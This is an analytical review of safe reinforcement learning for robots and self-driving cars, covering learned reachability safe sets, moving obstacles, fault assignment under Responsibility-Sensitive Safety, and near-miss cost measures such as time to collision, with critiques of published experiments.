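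In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (June 2026), Jiang, Zhao and colleagues used a learned safe set as the cost for a real driving problem. They trained an agent to steer a car around a stationary obstacle and back into its lane on a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. From 15 m/s, the speed in their road test, a car on such a surface needs about 38 metres to stop. In the simulation, the centre of the obstacle is at the 40-metre mark and both car and obstacle are 5 metres long, so a car that starts at zero has a gap of only 35 metres and has to swerve.

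A swerve that misses the obstacle can still send the car into a spin. Jiang and colleagues therefore defined h as approximately the worse of two margins, one for the gap between car and obstacle and one for how close the car is to losing stability.

The data for estimating V came from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional test drivers in a production car. About 35% of the trajectories involved a collision. Adding mirrored and shifted copies increased the data to about 4.4 million transitions. A neural network then learned V as a function of six variables describing the car's motion and its position relative to the obstacle. As the speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, the learned unsafe region extended further in front of the obstacle, as it should.

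The cost at each step was V divided by a constant and clipped to between 0 and 1, so it was zero inside the learned safe set and increased outside it. The agent then trained in simulation with a Lagrangian method, using the correction terms from industrial controllers that Achiam described. One baseline replaced V with h, so its cost covered only violations in the present state. The other kept V but updated λ in the ordinary way. These are the averages over ten training seeds:

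| Cost and update of λ | Collision-free | Reached the goal | Highest V | Mean steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safe set, corrected update | 100% | 100% | −0.019 | 0.093 rad |
| Present violations only, corrected update | 100% | 70% | −0.001 | 0.103 rad |
| Learned safe set, ordinary update | 100% | 90% | −0.017 | 0.115 rad |

All three versions avoided every collision, so this experiment provides no evidence that the safe set prevents collisions. The reward already included a penalty for hitting the obstacle, which may have been enough. The safe set seems to have helped after the swerve, since reaching the goal meant getting to the 80-metre mark without leaving the road or turning too far. But if the percentages represent ten runs each, the difference between ten successes and seven could easily be luck. If three failures fell at random among 20 runs, all three would land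 in the second group about one time in ten. The comparison of V also favours the two versions that trained on V.

Jiang and colleagues set the limit on total discounted cost at 1, which allows a step outside the learned set. If that set were exact, a single step outside it would mean that the worst disturbance could force a violation. The policies in the table did better than the limit required, since on average their highest V was below zero.

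Jiang and colleagues also tested the first version on a real car with its electronic stability control switched off, comparing it with a conventional planner and controller. Both systems avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy had a lower peak sideways speed (0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s) and a smaller peak steering angle (4.96 degrees, compared with 11.25 degrees). It is hard to tell how much the safe set contributed, because the paper appears to report one run of each system and the two differ in much more than the safe set.

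### Models, dimensions and caution

Whether a safe set is correct depends on the model of motion used to compute it. If the floor is slippery and the robot can brake at only 0.3 m/s², it needs 1.67 metres to stop from 1 m/s, and it can no longer avoid a collision from the state that was safe at the start of this section. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating hidden properties such as friction from the robot's recent movements. Its filter predicts the result of each candidate action and adds a margin for prediction error. The mathematical guarantee applies to the average rate of cost, so it does not rule out an individual collision.

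Other methods require a model of how the robot moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) describes one that restricts a robot's actions to those that keep it within its constraints. With this method, a real robot continued learning while it played air hockey. The method also assumes that someone has already written constraints that account for the future as well as the present.

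Computing the set exactly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, the example of the robot and the wall needs 10,000 points, but a system with six variables needs a trillion. According to Ganai, Gao and Herbert, engineers have used the grid method in practice only on systems with up to six variables. Their survey also lists results for learned approximations on much larger systems: a simulated runner with 18 variables, robots with up to 112 variables, mostly simulated laser readings, and a walking robot that uses camera images.

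Nobody can compute the true safe set for most of these systems, so it is hard to know how accurate the learned one is. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) includes a check on two systems where the answer is known, one of which is a particle that, like our robot, moves along a line. Such a check can expose a bad learning rule but can't certify a network trained on a more complicated system. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) acknowledges that its learned version does not by itself guarantee safety.

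Learning can also introduce an error that no amount of data will remove. Repeated updates with the equation for V aren't guaranteed to converge to a single answer, so most methods use a discounted version, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) credits to Fisac and colleagues:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), minimum over a of V(s′) }

Discounting gives some weight to the present, when the robot hasn't hit anything yet, so it makes states look safer than they are. Suppose the robot is 1.9 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. It needs 2 metres to stop, so the true value is 0.1. With half-second steps and γ = 0.9, the discounted value is about −0.25, and the robot counts as safe although it will hit the wall at 0.45 m/s. The error shrinks as γ approaches 1, and Jiang and colleagues used 0.99.

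Setting h to zero in all safe states, instead of letting it go negative, would keep the boundary in the right place, but the network would then have to distinguish zero from very small positive numbers. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) instead changes the update rule so that its only solution is exactly the original value function.

Errors in the other direction make an agent too cautious. A method that prepares for the worst disturbance at every step may give up much reward to avoid something that almost never happens. Thomas and colleagues proved their guarantee for an agent that assumes its model's worst prediction, but in practice they used the average prediction because assuming the worst hampered exploration. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* describes most approximations of inevitable collision states as either overly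 conservative or lacking proper guarantees.

If chance plays a part, there may be no state from which a violation is impossible. Ganai, Gong and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no question with the probability φ(s) that the policy will commit a violation at some point after state s:

φ(s) = max{ 1[s unsafe], E( φ(s′) ) }

Their agent gives more weight to reward where the safest policy has a low φ, and more weight to reducing cost where φ is high. It minimises total cost, because an agent that minimises only its worst violation could go on committing smaller ones indefinitely. A robot that has entered a hazard circle therefore has a reason to drive out.

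Probabilities also help when people or other robots are moving nearby. Althoff and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that so many states in a crowd can count as making a collision inevitable that a robot has to stop and wait too often. They let the robot proceed if its estimated probability of a collision is low enough.

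## Obstacles that move

Suppose the robot from the previous section is driving at 1 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s², and detects an object 2 metres ahead with its range sensor. If the object is standing still, the robot can stop in half a metre. If the object is approaching at 2 m/s, the two collide after about 0.76 seconds, before the robot can stop.

The sensor gives the same reading in both cases. A policy that chooses its action from that single scan must respond to both in the same way, although one requires swerving immediately.

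### Working out how fast something is moving

An agent can estimate the object's speed by comparing successive scans. If the robot scans ten times a second, the gap shrinks by 10 centimetres between scans when the object is still and by 30 when it is approaching. The agent subtracts its own movement and attributes the rest to the object. If each reading can be wrong by 3 centimetres, the estimated speed can be wrong by 0.6 m/s. Readings half a second apart would give a much better estimate, but by then the approaching object would be only half a metre away.

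The robots in Safety-Gymnasium sense their own velocity, but their simulated lidar shows only how close other objects are, not how fast those objects are moving. An agent can estimate their speed from the lidar only if it has some record of earlier scans. The agents that Ji and colleagues trained on single-robot tasks used simple feed-forward networks, which have no memory.

Some methods designed for moving obstacles also leave out velocity. In *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm keeps an up-to-date map of the distance to the nearest surface. The agent loses reward when its gripper comes within a set margin of an obstacle, and the penalty is the same whether the obstacle is approaching or moving away. Haque and colleagues still report that their method had more successes and fewer collisions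 than the methods they compared it with. The agent is also given its progress through the task, which could indicate where the objects will move next if they move in much the same way each time.

### Fixed paths, reactions and aims

An agent only needs to know the time to avoid an object on a known, fixed path. Suppose a trolley blocks a doorway for the first 2 seconds of every 10, and a robot takes 3 seconds to get through. The robot can safely enter at any time from second 2 to second 7. At second 8 the doorway is still empty, but a robot that enters then will be inside when the trolley returns. Because the unsafe region depends on the time, the designer has to add time to the state, which makes the problem an ordinary CMDP again.

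Each gremlin in Safety Gym moves around a small circle, and its position on the circle depends only on the simulation clock, not on the robot. A robot that stays outside the circle can ignore that position and treat the gremlin as a slightly larger stationary obstacle. The gremlin's velocity matters only if the robot cuts through the circle.

GUARD's ghosts react to the robot. Zhao and colleagues give the rule for their movement, which within the permitted area is

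ghost's velocity = k × (robot's position − ghost's position) if they are more than r apart, otherwise 0

where k and r are settings. A ghost 4 metres away therefore moves twice as fast as one 2 metres away, and it slows down as it gets closer. If r is larger than the distance at which contact counts, the ghost stops short, and a robot that stands still is safe. If r is smaller, the ghost can run into a parked robot. Zhao and colleagues describe ghosts as adversarial, but a ghost doesn't anticipate anything. An agent could learn to lure one away from the goal and then double back.

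Zhao and colleagues trained agents among eight stationary hazards and, separately, among eight "ghosts", hazards that chase the agent, with the same cost rule. Each result is an average over two training runs. Without constraints, the final cost was higher among ghosts for eight of the nine robots. For a six-jointed arm, it rose from 15 to 49 per episode. With a Lagrangian method, the cost was lower among ghosts for six of the nine. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safe algorithms are resilient to harder constraints, but the ghosts may not be much harder to avoid, because they are slow and may stop short. Some of the variation between runs is also hard to attribute to the ghosts. For example, the unconstrained reward of a three-jointed arm was 20 among stationary hazards and 95 among ghosts.

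People and drivers have aims of their own. Someone walking to a lift may step aside for a robot or expect it to step aside, unlike an obstacle that follows a script or chases the robot. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher et al., 2024) gives the example of two vehicles that meet at a narrow corridor. Entering is riskier than waiting, because neither vehicle can reliably predict the other's actions. A rule that labels the corridor unsafe would keep the agent out. The paper's method instead limits the expected future cost from every state the agent can reach and every action it may take there, which lets the agent learn to get through the corridor safely.

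The expected cost depends on how other drivers behaved during training. If simulated drivers give way 99 times in 100 and real ones 90 times in 100, an agent that relies on them to give way will face ten times the risk it faced in training.

Assuming the worst about people avoids this problem but requires a lot of space. A robot moving at 1 m/s needs one second and half a metre to stop, and a person can walk about 1.4 metres in that time. To be sure of stopping before any contact, the robot has to stay 1.9 metres from everyone, which is impossible in most corridors. Even then, someone can walk into the robot after it has stopped.

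Zhou and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator where the agent could hit pedestrians, kerbs and other obstacles. The method reduces the weight of the task reward wherever the estimated future cost is high. Compared with Recovery RL, which hands control to a second policy when the estimated risk is too great, it reduced collisions by about two thirds, from 0.24 to 0.078. It also reduced the reward by a third, from 125 to 83, a loss that Zhou and colleagues call small. The agent is rewarded for progress along the route, so collisions for the same progress fell by about half. On driving data from Nuro, the self-driving company where most of the researchers worked, the collision rate fell by only 2%, although harsh braking fell by 38%.

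### Safety-Gymnasium's button tasks

In Safety-Gymnasium's button tasks, a robot has to press whichever button is lit while gremlins move around the room. Ji and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms and compared them with PPO, which ignores cost. With the wheeled robot on level 1, PPO earned a reward of 15.7 at a cost of 399, about 16 times the limit of 25. The highest reward for a constrained algorithm was 1.3, or 8% of PPO's, and that algorithm exceeded the cost limit. Only two stayed within the limit, one with a reward of 0.1 and the other with a negative reward.

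The results were similar for other robots. The table shows the reward of the best constrained agent that met the limit, as a percentage of PPO's reward on the same task. For comparison, it includes level 1 of the goal task, where only stationary hazards carry a cost.

| Robot | PPO's cost, button | PPO's cost, goal | Best reward within the limit, button | Best reward within the limit, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
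| Point (simplest robot) | 151 | 48 | Below zero | 72% |
| Car (two driven wheels) | 399 | 59 | 0.7% | 57% |
| Racecar | 343 | 106 | No agent met the limit | 119% |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 | 45 | 10% | 29% |
| Doggo (four legs) | 189 | 57 | 2% | 30% |

The button tasks have three sources of cost: moving obstacles, stationary hazards and wrong buttons. The robot can't avoid the buttons altogether, because it must touch the correct one to earn any reward. The table doesn't separate the three sources, so any of them could account for most of the cost, and the results don't establish that these algorithms can't cope with moving obstacles.

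Safety Gym's software reports a separate cost for each kind of element, so researchers could publish how much of the total cost comes from gremlins. They could also keep the gremlins still and train the same agents again. If the reward stayed near zero, movement would not be the main problem.

The agents that met the limit may have learned to do very little. A robot parked well away from the buttons, the hazards and the gremlins' circles incurs no cost. Several of the Doggo agents had costs below 4 and almost no reward, which fits this explanation. Their networks had no memory, which may have made it harder to time a path past a gremlin, but Ji and colleagues did not test that.

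### A humanoid among twenty moving obstacles

*DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that uses velocity directly. It trains a humanoid robot to reach a goal among moving obstacles. One policy chooses how the robot should accelerate and turn, and a second, trained beforehand, moves its legs. The method uses a control barrier function based on relative motion, which treats an obstacle as safe when

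closing speed ≤ μ + λ × (sideways speed)²

The closing speed is how fast the robot and obstacle are approaching each other along the line between them, and the sideways speed is their relative speed perpendicular to that line. The terms μ and λ depend on the situation, and the limit is looser when the obstacle is far away. An object approaching at 2 m/s can break the limit at a distance where a stationary one would not.

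Earlier methods of this kind correct an unsafe action before the robot carries it out, even during training. Park and colleagues let the simulated robot carry out the original action, so that it experiences the consequences of its mistakes. They use the correction only to calculate a penalty, which grows with the difference between the original and corrected actions. Breaking the barrier condition also reduces any positive reward. Separately, the reward function subtracts 100 for leaving the permitted area but only 55 for hitting an obstacle.

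Training became harder in stages, ending with 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 m/s. Park and colleagues counted a method as successful once the robot reached its goal in at least 95% of test episodes. They compared their own method with two versions of CBF-RL, an earlier method in which the robot carries out the corrected actions during training. One adds up the penalties for all nearby obstacles, and the other uses only the most urgent one.

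| Method | Obstacles up to 0.6 m/s | Obstacles up to 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| DODGER | 95% after 114 million steps | 95% after 536 million steps |
| CBF-RL, most urgent obstacle | 95% after 277 million steps | 88.5% after 1,200 million steps |
| CBF-RL, all obstacles | 72.3% after 600 million steps | 0.4% after 1,200 million steps |

When the obstacles moved a third faster, DODGER needed nearly five times as much training, and the weakest method went from fairly good to useless. A benchmark with slow obstacles could therefore hide large differences between algorithms. Park and colleagues give a single figure for each method, so chance could explain some of the gap, but probably not a difference as large as 95% against 0.4%.

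They also tried other barrier formulas. One, based on a "collision cone", restricts any motion that points the robot towards an obstacle. With it, only 1% of episodes ended in a collision, which would look excellent on its own, but 76% ended because the robot ran out of time. A formula based on distance did reach 95%, after 166 million steps. This doesn't show that velocity is unnecessary, because the filter uses the rate at which the distance changes. With the distance formula, the policy also commanded turns at close to the maximum rate 87% of the time, compared with 5% for DODGER's own formula. The robot actually turned that fast 19% of the time, compared with about 1%.

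Finally, Park and colleagues tested the policy on a real humanoid among five pedestrians, after training it with obstacles moving at up to 0.8 m/s. The robot reached its goal without a collision, despite serious errors in its speed estimates. The tracking software at first took two people for one, and when its estimate of their combined size changed, it inferred movement although they were almost still. Another pedestrian's estimated speed was 0.9 m/s, which is above the training range but slower than an ordinary walk. The test is encouraging, but people who can see a robot may also step around it, so one run can't show how much of the avoidance was due to the robot.

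Neither the DODGER experiments nor those on GUARD test agents trained among stationary obstacles on moving ones. GUARD would make this easy, since a group could train an agent on its stationary hazards and test it on its moving ghosts without changing anything else. Until someone does this, a good score among stationary hazards is only weak evidence that an agent would be safe in a warehouse with forklifts.

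### Who caused the collision

A contact cost doesn't depend on who caused the contact. If someone pushes a trolley into a parked robot, the robot incurs the same cost as if it had driven into the trolley.

This can distort training. Suppose people bump into the robot on an average of 10 steps per episode, whatever it does. A limit of 25 then leaves 15 steps for contacts the robot can influence. If unavoidable contacts averaged 30 steps, no policy would meet the limit. A Lagrangian method would keep raising λ until the agent ignored its task, without making anyone safer.

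The designer could exempt a robot that is standing still. Roboticists call this standard passive safety, and it requires the robot to already be at rest if a collision happens. It is sensible for a slow robot in a corridor, but on a motorway it would excuse a car that stops in the fast lane and is hit by a lorry.

Exempting every collision that someone else caused would also be too lenient. If another driver runs a red light and the agent has time to brake, it should brake, but a safety constraint that assigns no cost to such collisions gives it no reason to.

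The safe set suggests another way to assign fault. The agent caused the danger if it could have stayed in the safe set but chose an action that left it. If another driver's unexpected behaviour made staying in the set impossible, that driver caused the danger. This requires first deciding which behaviour the agent should expect, because an agent that must prepare for anything another car can physically do can hardly drive in traffic.

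### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for making this decision for cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by traffic can't escape if its neighbour swerves into it. RSS therefore requires that a self-driving car never cause a collision, provided that others behave within stated limits.

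The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car might accelerate at up to a until it responds, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the gap becomes too small, the duty to brake falls on the rear car.

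Other rules forbid cutting in recklessly and require caution where visibility is poor. A car with right of way must still yield to a driver who wrongly takes it. A car that can avoid a collision without causing another must do so, no matter who created the danger.

A designer could turn these duties into a cost function that assigns a cost of 1 to each step on which the agent breaks a duty. The agent would then incur a cost for following too closely, long before any contact, but none for being hit while waiting at a red light.

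The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The first row of the table gives the result, and each of the others changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| The rear car responds in half a second | 40.4 m |
| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
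| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| The front car stops instantly | 81.5 m |

RSS doesn't determine which row is right, because that depends on how much risk people will accept. Koopman, Osyk and Weast raised a related objection in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Friction and slope affect braking, and they can change while a car is already braking hard. Allowing for the worst combination could require gaps so long that the car is of little use in traffic. Even with a gap of 56.5 metres, other drivers would often move into it, and the car would have to fall back each time.

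Another objection is that avoiding fault doesn't always prevent harm. Suppose the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly while the rear car is following at exactly 56.5 metres. In the worst case the rule allows, the rear car crashes into the front car at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and its passengers are injured even though it kept the required distance.

An agent might also learn to exploit the rules. The distance rule makes the car behind responsible for keeping its distance, so if that car follows too closely, an agent in front incurs no cost for braking sharply without a reason. A designer would need a separate cost for provoking collisions.

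Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) relies on lanes, priority rules and a shared idea of reasonable driving, none of which exist in a hospital corridor. Before a cost function could assign fault there, someone would have to decide whether a robot must give way to a nurse with a trolley, and what the robot may assume about a child who starts to run.

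## Near-misses

The distance rule in RSS treats a car as unsafe when it follows too closely, even if it hits nothing. A contact cost counts only collisions, so it is zero for a car that passes a pedestrian with 10 centimetres to spare, just as it would be if the pedestrian were across the street. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes this gap in published rewards for self-driving cars. The simplest ones subtract a fixed amount for a collision and nothing otherwise, so they score a drive full of near-collisions the same as a careful one.

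A designer can assign near-misses their own cost, but must first define a near-miss. The common measures differ on which situations are dangerous.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is distance. A near-miss occurs when the gap d between two bodies falls below a threshold:

d < d_safe

Time to collision (TTC) also takes speed into account. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as the most used measure and traces it to Hayward in 1972. For two cars in one lane it is

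TTC = gap / (speed of rear car − speed of front car)

if the rear car is faster, and infinite otherwise. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, gives a general definition: the time until the predicted paths of two road users bring them into contact, or infinity if they never meet. The prediction often assumes that both keep their present speed and direction.

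Post-encroachment time (PET) applies when two bodies pass through the same spot one after the other:

PET = (time the second body arrives) − (time the first body leaves)

*Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment* (2022) defines this measure for the point where the paths of two vehicles conflict. The measure is calculated from what happened, so it needs no prediction.

The table shows the three measures for four situations in which nothing touches, so the contact cost is zero in each. The pedestrian in the third situation walks at 1.4 m/s.

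| Situation | Smallest gap | Lowest TTC | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car passes a standing pedestrian at 10 m/s | 0.1 m | Infinite | None |
| A car follows another, both at 20 m/s | 1 m | Infinite | 0.05 s |
| A pedestrian leaves the path of a car half a second before it arrives at 10 m/s | 0.7 m | Infinite | 0.5 s |
| A car brakes steadily at 2 m/s² and stops behind a queue | 2 m | 1.4 s | None |

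Time to collision is infinite in the three dangerous situations and short in the fourth, which is ordinary driving. The standing pedestrian is just outside the car's predicted path, although a small swerve would hit them. The following car isn't closing the gap, but if the car in front braked at 8 m/s², the two would collide half a second later, before most drivers could respond.

Some versions of time to collision do take the standing pedestrian into account. *Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) divides the distance between two vehicles by the speed at which it is shrinking, even if they are not on course to collide. It uses the result as a per-step constraint, with a correcting layer like that of Dalal and colleagues. For a car at 10 m/s and a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, this formula gives 1.00 seconds if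 the pedestrian is 10 centimetres to the side of the car's path and 1.09 seconds if they are 3 metres away from it. The formula therefore hardly distinguishes a near-miss from safely passing someone on the pavement.

Measuring distance identifies the first three situations but leaves out speed. A gap of 1 metre is alarming on a motorway but normal in a car park.

### From a measure to a cost

Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a penalty for collisions with a continuous penalty for risk, such as one based on time to collision. They cite the argument that a very short time to collision calls for an immediate response, while a small distance may be harmless. The table supports the claim about distance but not the one about time to collision, since the car stopping behind the queue is already braking as it should.

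Two measures in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* fit easily into a CMDP. One is the total time for which TTC stays below a target value τ, and the other also counts how far below τ it falls. As costs per step, they are

c = 1 if TTC < τ, otherwise 0

c = max(0, τ − TTC)

Summing either cost over an episode and multiplying by the step length gives the corresponding measure. A limit on the average of that measure is an ordinary average-cost constraint.

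Post-encroachment time is harder to use, because the present positions of two bodies don't show when the first one left a spot. The designer has to add that time to the state, much as Sauté RL adds the remaining budget. The cost also comes only when the second body reaches the spot, which may be some time after the risky decision.

Researchers choose very different values for τ. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) cite a range of 1.5 to 5 seconds from earlier research and choose 4. Below 4 seconds, their reward includes the term

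(TTC/4)² − 1

which falls to −1 as a collision approaches. They also set a comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s² and a gap of 2 metres in standing traffic. A car that stops behind a queue in exactly this way is the fourth case in the table. Its penalty reaches −0.88, close to the worst possible, for a stop that follows their own settings.

No single threshold suits every speed. A car approaching a stationary object at speed v, with a maximum braking rate of b, can stop in time only if

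TTC ≥ v/(2b)

With b = 6 m/s², v/(2b) is 2.5 seconds at 30 m/s and 0.4 seconds at 5 m/s. A TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds would therefore warn the fast car a second too late to prevent the collision by braking, and the slow car about a second before it needed to brake. Subtracting v/(2b) from TTC gives the time left before the car must start to brake. This measure has a natural threshold of zero, but the designer has to know how hard the car can brake.

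### How well near-misses indicate risk

The argument for a near-miss cost has three premises: near-misses indicate a risk of collision, they happen often enough for an agent to learn from them, and penalising them reduces collisions.

Traffic-safety researchers have worked on the first premise since the late 1960s. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) uses "conflict" to mean a situation in which two road users will probably collide unless one takes evasive action. According to FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model Overview*, engineers study conflicts on the understanding that their frequency correlates with collision risk. Crashes are so infrequent and random that identifying a dangerous junction from its crash record may take years, and an unbuilt junction has no crash record.

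The manual for the agency's conflict-counting software, FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, more cautiously says that such measures correlate "to some degree" with past crashes at intersections. Traffic volume may explain some of that correlation, since a busy intersection is likely to have more conflicts and more crashes. *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1* notes that studies using last-second manoeuvres in place of crashes assume that the two are positively correlated.

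The ratio of near-misses to crashes also varies widely. In the 100-Car study, researchers recorded about 2 million miles of everyday driving around Washington, DC. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from that study, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. According to *Crashing Left vs. Right*, a larger American study, SHRP 2, recorded 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes, or about 1.6 near-crashes per crash. Definitions may explain much of the difference, because SHRP 2 counted any contact, and even a single tyre leaving the road, as a crash. Researchers therefore can't use a general ratio to calculate an agent's crash rate from its near-miss count.

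The number of near-crashes counted in the same recordings can depend on the definition used. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists several published definitions. One includes any car that follows another by less than 0.6 seconds, while another requires braking at 1.5 m/s² together with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². A car that steadily follows half a second behind another meets the first definition but not the second.

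The 100-Car and SHRP 2 definitions both require a rapid evasive manoeuvre. A distracted driver who passes within 10 centimetres of a pedestrian without noticing has not had a near-crash, and an agent that never brakes or swerves can't have one, however close it passes. This is one reason to be careful about applying results for human drivers to trained agents. Another is that an agent may respond much faster than a person, so a gap that is dangerous for a driver may be safe for the agent. The agent may also fail in ways that a driver wouldn't, for example by driving into a lorry it hasn't detected.

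A physical argument also supports the first premise. Two bodies can't touch without first being close, so an agent that always kept a metre from everything would never collide. But an agent that only halves its close approaches may collide as often as before, if the ones it eliminated would not have led to collisions.

### Frequency and learning

The second premise has stronger support. *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation*, a report from the highway agency's research centre (TFHRC), gives conflict counts from simulations of 83 intersections. The first three listed had 42 to 70 conflicts per hour, or roughly one a minute, mostly between a car and the one behind it.

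Counting near-misses as cost could help with the car that may collide only once in 2,000 km, and so has a collision in only about one training batch in 67. If it had 11 near-crashes per collision, as in the 100-Car data, about one batch in six would contain a near-crash, which is still sparse. A looser definition of a near-crash could supply some cost in every batch, but more of that cost would come from ordinary driving, so it would be less closely tied to collisions.

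In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) argue that an agent with an indicator cost has to visit many unsafe states before it learns to avoid them. They trained a small wheeled robot with either a penalty for collisions only or a penalty based on rules such as "don't drive forward when there is an obstacle close in front". When a rule covered the robot's situation, the algorithm sampled similar situations and penalised the policy according to how often it would break the rule in them.

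In an unfamiliar room with stationary and moving obstacles, the robot trained on collisions alone reached an average of 6.4 goals, with a collision cost of 25.5. With the second penalty, which applies before contact, it reached 7.7 goals with a cost of 17.9. A Lagrangian method using the collision cost had a similar cost of 18.2 but reached only 2.5 goals. These results favour penalising the robot before contact, though the rules also gave it knowledge about navigation that the collision penalty did not.

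### A robot arm with a safety margin

Testing the third premise requires comparing agents trained with only a contact cost to agents that also have a near-miss cost. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed rewards and did not run this experiment. Of three studies from 2026, one on a robot arm and two on driving, only the robot arm study makes this comparison.

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach a target beyond two upright pillars. The arm can pass through a pillar, but it receives a penalty of 0.2 for each step it does so. The policy receives the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the position of the target, but nothing about the pillars. It can still learn from the penalties where not to go, because the pillars are always in almost the same places. Every step also carries a penalty of 0.05, so the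 reward favors the shortest path that just misses the pillars.

A second group of agents had the same contact penalty and another for coming within 80 mm of a pillar:

1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²

per step, where d is the gap in millimetres. At 48 mm this is about 0.24 per step, and at 10 mm about 1.15. Hao also raised the contact penalty for further agents, to check whether a harsher penalty would have the same effect. (The agents with the proximity penalty had a penalty for rising above the pillars too, but the arm never went that high.)

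All agents were trained with pillars of radius 30 mm. The table shows how close they came to a pillar of that size, and how often they reached the target without touching a pillar, for each of three pillar sizes.

| Penalty | Closest approach | Safe success, 30 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Contact, 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
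| Contact, 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Contact, 0.2, and proximity | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

With pillars of the training size, the difference in safe success between the first and last rows could be due to chance. Collisions fell from 6.5% of episodes to none, but the agents with the proximity penalty failed to reach the target more often. The penalty had a large benefit only when the pillars were thicker than in training. The policy can't detect their size, so it follows the same path even when they are thicker. An increase of 25 mm therefore causes a collision if the margin is 10 mm, but not if it is 48 mm.

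Making the contact penalty 50 times as large didn't reliably create this margin. A contact penalty of any size is the same at a gap of 1 mm as at 50 mm, so it gives the agent no direct reason to prefer the wider path. Only two of the ten agents with a contact penalty of 10 still had a safe success rate of at least 50% with the thickest pillars, compared with all 30 agents that had the proximity penalty. Hao doesn't rule out that an even larger contact penalty would work.

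The proximity penalty also ended collisions earlier in training. Half the agents trained with it had stopped colliding by their first evaluation, at 15,000 steps, whereas reaching that point with the contact penalty alone took about 127,500 steps. Giving the agents the pillars' positions and thicknesses didn't remove the advantage.

The margin made the path about 19% longer. At the end of training, agents with the proximity penalty reached the target in 93.5% of episodes, compared with 99% for the other agents. When Hao doubled the penalty's weight, three of ten agents never learned to reach the target. This is good evidence that a proximity penalty can produce a useful margin, and that too strong a penalty can keep an agent from learning its task. But Hao put the penalty in the reward and did not test constrained methods, so the experiment doesn't show how a limit on near-misses would perform.

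### Near-miss costs in driving

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, used contact and near-miss costs together at a simulated intersection. The agent has to cope with a cyclist who may run a red light, a car alongside and a car that follows only 1 metre behind. Each has its own contact cost of 50 and its own near-miss cost:

c = 5 × (1 − TTC/1.5)² × H

when TTC is below 1.5 seconds, and zero otherwise. H estimates how severe the collision would be. The collision rates in 100 test episodes were as follows, rounded to whole numbers:

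| Method | Collisions |
|---|---|
| PPO, no constraints | 44% |
| PPO with a standard Lagrangian method | 23% |
| GradS, a method for conflicting constraints | 46% |
| BAP-SRL, the new method | 9% |

These results don't show what the near-miss cost contributed, because all the constrained methods used it. The reward contains a similar risk term, so even plain PPO was trained with a near-miss penalty, yet it collided in 44% of episodes. GradS reduced the near-miss cost during training but did not effectively reduce collisions. The seven constrained methods differed little in average near-miss cost, from 0.48 to 0.63, but their collision rates ranged from 9% to 46%.

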